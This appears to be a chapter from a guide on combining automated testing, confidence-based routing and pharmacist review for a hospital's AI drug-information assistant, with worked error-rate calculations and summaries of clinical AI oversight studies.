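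Their override rates are identical and match the assistant's error rate exactly, which might reassure a manager about both. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also had an override rate close to the assistant's error rate. Their final answers differed from CORA's in at least 98 of 736 decisions, or 13%, and CORA was wrong in 12.5%. But CORA had been right in 67 of those 98 decisions.

Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If the rate drops from 1% to 0.5%, the assistant may have improved or the pharmacists may have stopped reading. A steady catch rate on planted errors would point to a better assistant, while a falling one would mean the pharmacists are missing more errors.

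## Combining tests and human review in one system

The hospital's tests put the assistant's error rate at 5.3%, after a correction for the grader's mistakes, and planted errors put the pharmacists' catch rate at 70%. How many wrong answers still reach a ward also depends on which answers the pharmacists see. The *residual error rate* is the share of answers still wrong after review:

residual error rate = error rate × (1 − share of wrong answers sent to review × catch rate)

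If every wrong answer goes to a pharmacist, the residual rate is 5.3% × (1 − 0.7), or 1.6%. If half of them do, it is 3.4%.

### Three ways to route answers

The team can write rules in advance that route answers by type of question, so that every answer about a maximum dose goes to a pharmacist and every answer about a brand name goes straight to the nurse. These rules are easy to explain and audit, and they don't rely on the model's estimate of its own reliability. But the system also needs a way to sort the questions. A simple keyword filter would miss "Can I give her two of the 20s?", which is a dose question that doesn't contain the word "dose".

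Routing by harm takes into account who the patient is and how the answer will be used. A question about a common painkiller is riskier if the patient is a newborn, or if the answer will go on a chart that the whole ward uses. The software can only apply this rule if it can read the patient's record or prompt the nurse for these details.

With routing by confidence, the software sends a pharmacist the assistant's lowest-confidence answers. This can pick out one doubtful answer among a hundred sound ones of the same type, but it misses high-confidence errors. The hospital should therefore use rules based on answer type and potential harm to pick the answers a pharmacist must always see, and use confidence to choose among the rest.

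### When a review is worth its cost

Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, h the harm a wrong answer does, d the catch rate and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected harm is e × h. With review, only the errors that the pharmacist misses do harm, so the expected total is e × (1 − d) × h + c. Review is cheaper if

e × h × d > c

or, to put it as a threshold for the chance of error,

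e > c ÷ (h × d)

Suppose a review costs $3 (three minutes of a pharmacist's time at $60 an hour) and a wrong brand name does $5 of harm. The harm weights of 10 and 100 from the earlier example then make a wrong interaction cost $50 and a wrong maximum dose $500. With a catch rate of 70%:

| Kind of question | Harm of a wrong answer | Review pays above | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand names | $5 | 86% | 8% |
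| Interactions | $50 | 8.6% | 4% |
| Maximum doses | $500 | 0.86% | 1% |

Answers about brand names aren't worth reviewing, even though the assistant gets them wrong most often. Answers about maximum doses are worth reviewing on average, but this result depends on a very uncertain guess about harm. If each wrong dose caused $5,000 of harm, review would be worth its cost when the chance of error was above 0.086%. Answers about interactions fall below the threshold for review on average, but one with a 15% chance of being wrong is well above it, so a confidence score would be most useful for interactions.

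The rule leaves out several things, most seriously that a reviewer can change a right answer to a wrong one. For maximum doses, the error rate is 1%, so a pharmacist who catches 70% of the errors corrects 0.7% of all answers. If she also changes 1% of the right doses to wrong ones, she introduces errors into 0.99% of all answers, and her review adds more errors than it removes. A pharmacist who looks the dose up should introduce far fewer errors than that.

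The rule also treats each review separately, although a pharmacist with 500 answers to check will probably check each of them less carefully than one with 50. It doesn't count the harm done while a nurse waits for the answer. It also leaves out the law and a patient's wish to have a person decide, which can require review even when the calculation doesn't favor it.

### The hospital's 10,000 answers

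Of the 10,000 answers the assistant gives in a month, 530 are wrong. The team sorts them by confidence into five equal groups (the split is invented):

| Group of 2,000 answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 318 | 15.9% |
| Second | 106 | 5.3% |
| Third | 53 | 2.7% |
| Fourth | 32 | 1.6% |
| Most confident | 21 | 1.1% |

The pharmacists review the least confident 20% of answers, which contain 318 of the 530 errors. They catch 70% of these, or 223, so 307 wrong answers remain, an error rate of 3.1%. Reviewing everything would leave 159 (1.6%) but would take 500 hours a month instead of 100.

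Of the 307 wrong answers that remain, 95 are in the group that the pharmacists reviewed. Reviewed answers are therefore still wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for unreviewed answers. A label such as "checked by a pharmacist" would lead nurses to trust the reviewed answers more, even though those answers are more likely to be wrong.

A *risk–coverage curve* shows the same data for every possible cut-off. The horizontal axis is the share of answers released without review, and the vertical axis is the error rate among them. For the hospital, some points on the curve are:

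| Released without review | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 530 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 212 | 2.7% |
| 60% | 106 | 1.8% |
| 40% | 53 | 1.3% |
| 20% | 21 | 1.1% |

The hospital's curve drops steeply at first and then levels off at about 1%, because the assistant gives some wrong answers high confidence scores. If the scores were useless, the curve would be flat at 5.3%, because any fifth of the answers would contain about 106 errors. If they were perfect, the error rate would fall to zero once the hospital held back the 5.3% of answers with the lowest scores. A team that wants fewer than 2% errors among its unreviewed answers could release 60% of answers, but it couldn't get below 0.5% by moving the cut-off between these points.

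The curve doesn't measure harm, so the team should still send every maximum-dose question to a pharmacist. If these are 5% of the questions, there are 500 a month, and about 100 of them are already in the least confident group. Reviewing the rest adds about 400 reviews to the 2,000.

### When people and confidence scores miss the same errors

The figure of 159 assumes that pharmacists catch 70% of all errors, including those in answers the assistant gave with high confidence. They may catch fewer, because the same outdated limit, such as 40 mg, can be in the assistant's training text, the pharmacist's memory and the hospital's old guide.

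Suppose the pharmacists still catch 70% of the errors in the least confident group but only 30% of the other 212:

| Catch rate outside the least confident group | Errors left after reviewing 20% | Errors left after reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 307 | 159 |
| 30% | 307 | 244 |

The first 2,000 reviews remove one error for every nine answers checked, or about $27 per error at $3 a review. The other 8,000 cost $162 per error removed if the catch rate stays at 70%, and $377 if it falls to 30%. If reviewing all 10,000 answers tired the pharmacists so much that their overall catch rate fell below 42%, they would catch fewer than the 223 errors they catch now with partial review.

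The hospital can find these shared errors with less effort by using a rule based on the type of question. It could send a pharmacist every answer about a drug whose limits have changed in the past two years, however confident the assistant is, and show her the regulator's current information. The team should also plant errors among confident answers, because a catch rate measured only on doubtful answers is weak evidence of the catch rate on confident ones.

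### How well confidence scores find errors

The hospital example assumes that 60% of the errors fall in the fifth with the lowest confidence scores, which may be optimistic. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested more than ten ways of scoring confidence on medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. They used 347,496 answers, with the reasoning behind each, from six open models of about 4 to 33 billion parameters. Most of the methods were small programs trained to predict whether an answer was right, and the researchers tested these programs on question sets they had not used for training.

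They measured how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones with the *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. They also report calibration error:

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.603 | 0.279 |
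| Program that reads the whole reasoning as text | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| The same, with information about its separate steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |

The best AUROC was 0.672. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a method with that AUROC would put only about 40% of the hospital's errors in the bottom fifth. Reaching 60% would require an AUROC of about 0.8. At 40%, the pharmacists would catch about 148 errors instead of 223, and the residual error rate would be 3.8%.

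Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between separating correct answers from incorrect ones and calibrating well. Their averages don't support this strongly, because the best-calibrated method had practically the same AUROC as the method with the highest AUROC. The medical results are more worrying, because nearly all the methods gave confidence scores that had little relation to accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

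All six models are small by current standards, so larger ones may do better. The researchers also left out methods that repeat the same question, because of the cost, and used a language model to grade the open-ended answers. A hospital that trained such a program on its own pharmacists' corrections might get better results, since the training questions would be the same kind the program handles in use. The researchers advise against using any of these scores to approve answers automatically in fields such as medicine.

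### A judge that can pass the question on

A confidence score doesn't come with a cut-off. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, choose the cut-offs so that a statistical limit applies to the errors that get through. Their system uses an LLM judge that has no reference answer:

1. The judge reads a question and a model's answer and decides whether the answer is correct. Its uncertainty comes from the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false", and is highest when they are equal.
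2. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
3. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, gives the judge the top three results, and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
4. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains and flags the answer for a person.

To set the thresholds, the user picks a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and runs the system on examples whose correct verdicts are known. For a given pair of thresholds, suppose the system accepts m verdicts and w of them are wrong. The upper limit on the true error rate is the rate R at which

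chance of w or fewer errors in m verdicts = 5%

With no errors, this gives the 3 ÷ n rule. The system uses the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the upper limit below 10%.

The table gives the percentage of answers left for people when the judge was Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four they tried, and the answers came from the smaller Qwen3-8B. The columns are four public question sets:

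| Maximum error rate | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79 | 81 | 98 | 100 |
| 10% | 22 | 11 | 74 | 95 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 14 | 19 |

With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a limit of 20%, search raised the share of Natural Questions verdicts the system accepted from 7% to 82%. But a hospital would want a limit well below 5%, and even at 5% people have to check nearly everything. Larger judges might leave people less to check.

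The guarantee depends on conditions that a hospital would have to maintain. The examples must be drawn at random from the same kind of questions that the system will later receive. The hospital would have to reset the thresholds after any change to the task, the judge, the model being judged or the quality of the search results. However, when Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after three months, the error rates stayed below the limits even though more than half of the pages had changed.

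The guarantee also has a gap. The upper limit holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the system searches a very large number of pairs and picks the one that looks best, and some pairs will look good by luck. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and test a stricter version that accounts for the search. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a limit of 20%, the stricter version accepts 30% of verdicts on HotpotQA instead of 74%, and 5% on Natural Questions instead of 82%. They argue that this correction is much too cautious, since neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers, and that the simpler version works in practice. The simpler version's average error rate did stay at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of models and question sets. But an average over 100 trials doesn't show that 95 of them met the limit, as the guarantee requires.

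The limit applies to all the judge's accepted verdicts, but the hospital cares about the answers it releases. Suppose the system accepts 1,000 verdicts, 500 "correct" and 500 "wrong", and 100 of them are mistaken. That meets a 10% limit. But if all 100 mistakes are wrong answers that the judge marked "correct", 20% of the released answers are wrong. The hospital should set its limit on the "correct" verdicts alone.

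The known verdicts can be faulty too. Badshah and colleagues used a small language model to produce them by comparing each answer with a stored reference. In one example, the question is which North African country has a plain green flag, and the reference answer is Libya, which gave up that flag in 2011. The guarantee would cover agreement with such references, even when they are wrong. They also didn't test the last step with real reviewers, so the study can't show how many of the flagged answers people would judge correctly.

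### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual arrangement by having a language model check the clinician. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o and runs in the background of the patient record. When the clinician finishes part of the notes, the tool reads them and returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow rings a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but the clinician still makes the decision.

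The colours are a form of routing by harm and likelihood. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how hard it was to set the thresholds. In early tests, the tool issued too many red warnings for missing details of a patient's history, and clinicians may start to ignore warnings when there are too many. Penda relaxed that threshold but kept the red warning for missing vital signs.

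The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Within each clinic, Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians to have the tool. For the others, the tool ran in *shadow mode*, recording its warnings without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which group a visit belonged to, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

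The tool had much less effect in the first month. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, a difference that could be chance, and clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as those who couldn't see them. Penda then coached its staff, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. It also made the tool faster. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

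The shares of visits with an error, by the tool's final colour, show how well it sorted them:

| Error in | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

For treatment and diagnosis, a red rating meant an error was more likely. But a third of the treatments marked green also had an error, so a clinic that skipped human review for green ratings would miss many errors. For the choice of tests, the colours did not help predict errors. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, which makes all of these figures less certain. They also saw only the notes, so a tool that makes clinicians write fuller notes could improve the ratings without improving care to the same degree. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

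*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested whether patients did better. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial showed no clear benefit to patients. Notes were again better with the tool, and the trial found no serious harm caused by it.

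A review of 1,000 red warnings suggests the effect was small because clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. Experts judged 92% of the warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3%, and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinicians' decision on whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool. A related paper, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), reports that risks in clinicians' first notes were fully removed in 8.0% of visits. The denominator is all visits, including any whose first notes contained no risk.

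A good routing rule can still achieve little for the hospital if its pharmacists don't read the flagged answers and act on them. The team should therefore track how many flagged answers go out unchanged and look into the reasons.

### A physician who approves everything

A physician reviews every case in Google's g-AMIE, so the system does no routing. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how it interviews patients by text without giving them individual advice. A second program checks each message and removes anything that amounts to a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. The system then writes a case summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reads these alongside the full transcript and can edit them, approve the message or ask to speak to the patient.

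The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job under the same restrictions, and experienced physicians reviewed their work and g-AMIE's. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's interviews, summaries and proposals higher than those of either group, and the decisions made after review of its work were also better. Reviewing a case took physicians less time than a full consultation had in an earlier study.

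The comparison favours the system, because clinicians don't normally question a patient while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues accept that the study probably underestimates clinicians. One real output that they reproduce didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. A reviewer can easily miss an omission like this, since nothing on the page is wrong. The physician also sees the proposed diagnosis before forming her own, which encourages over-reliance. The hospital could keep the useful part of the design by gathering the facts first and giving the pharmacist the patient's weight, kidney function and current drugs before she works out a dose.

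### One reader or two

The best evidence for routing by an AI score comes from reading images, a different task from answering questions. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher-risk images, the areas the software marked as suspicious.

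Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the other group. To check what the radiologists had missed, the researchers counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The lighter review of low-scoring images therefore didn't noticeably increase missed cancers.

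Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so the trial doesn't support releasing low-risk results unread. The trial reduced the number of readings and also showed radiologists the software's marks. The extra cancers were probably found because of the marks, since fewer readings can hardly have helped. The hospital could apply the same principle by having one pharmacist check ordinary doses and two check children's doses.

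### Deciding when to release

Before launch, the team should write down which test results would stop it, because people may be tempted to explain away a bad result once the date is set. For answers that nobody will review, the team can use the cost rule to set the highest acceptable error rate. Reviewing answers about maximum doses is worth the cost if more than 0.86% of them are wrong, so the team should release them unreviewed only if the upper end of the error rate's confidence interval is below that. By the 3 ÷ n rule, this takes about 350 independent answers without an error, or about 3,500 if a wrong dose does $5,000 of harm.

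The limit for the whole system should allow for uncertainty about the pharmacists' catch rate, which was measured at 70% with an interval of 56–81%. That uncertainty alone means the residual error rate of 3.1% could be anywhere from 2.7% to 3.5%, so a team with a limit of 3.2% hasn't yet shown that its system meets the limit.

The assistant can run in shadow mode first, as Penda's tool did for half of its clinicians. Pharmacists answer questions as usual, the assistant's replies go only to a log, and the team later works out which replies the routing rule would have released.

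### Monitoring after release

Once the system is live, the pharmacists review only the fifth of answers with the lowest confidence. All 223 errors they catch each month come from that group, so their records will make it look as if the assistant is wrong only when its confidence is low. To find errors among the other answers, the team has to have a pharmacist look up a random sample of them from scratch.

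With 212 errors among 8,000 unreviewed answers, an audit of 200 answers a month would find about five errors. That is too few to measure the error rate well. After six months, the team would have about 32 errors in 1,200 answers, which gives an interval of 1.9–3.7% for the rate. A sudden rise could show up sooner, since a month's audit would find about 11 errors if the rate doubled. The team can audit a larger share of the more dangerous questions, as long as it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

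A model update can break the routing rule even if the new model is better. Suppose pharmacists review every answer with a confidence below 80%, which was 20% of the old version's answers. If only 8% of the new version's answers fall below that cut-off, pharmacists review less than half as many, and more errors may go straight to the wards. The team therefore has to rerun its test set, recheck the grader on the new replies and redraw the risk–coverage curve. It should also plant new errors, because the new version's mistakes may be harder to spot. Until it has finished these checks, it can run the new version in shadow mode. The team needs to repeat the tests whenever the dosing guide, search tool or instructions change.

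The team should turn each error found in use into a test question. The record should include the nurse's exact wording, the documents available to the assistant, its confidence, and whether a pharmacist saw the answer. If the assistant gave 40 mg with high confidence and nobody reviewed it, both the model and the routing rule failed. If a pharmacist approved the answer, the team can add it to the next batch of planted errors. The team should also write variations, such as the same question about a child or with the drug's brand name, to check whether a fix works beyond the original question.

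These questions belong in a separate set. If the team added 100 of them to its 1,000 random questions, the measured error rate would rise at first, because the assistant had failed them all, and fall later as the team fixed those errors one by one. Neither change would reflect how often hospital staff get a wrong answer. The team can measure that with the random questions alone and use the separate set to check that old mistakes don't come back.
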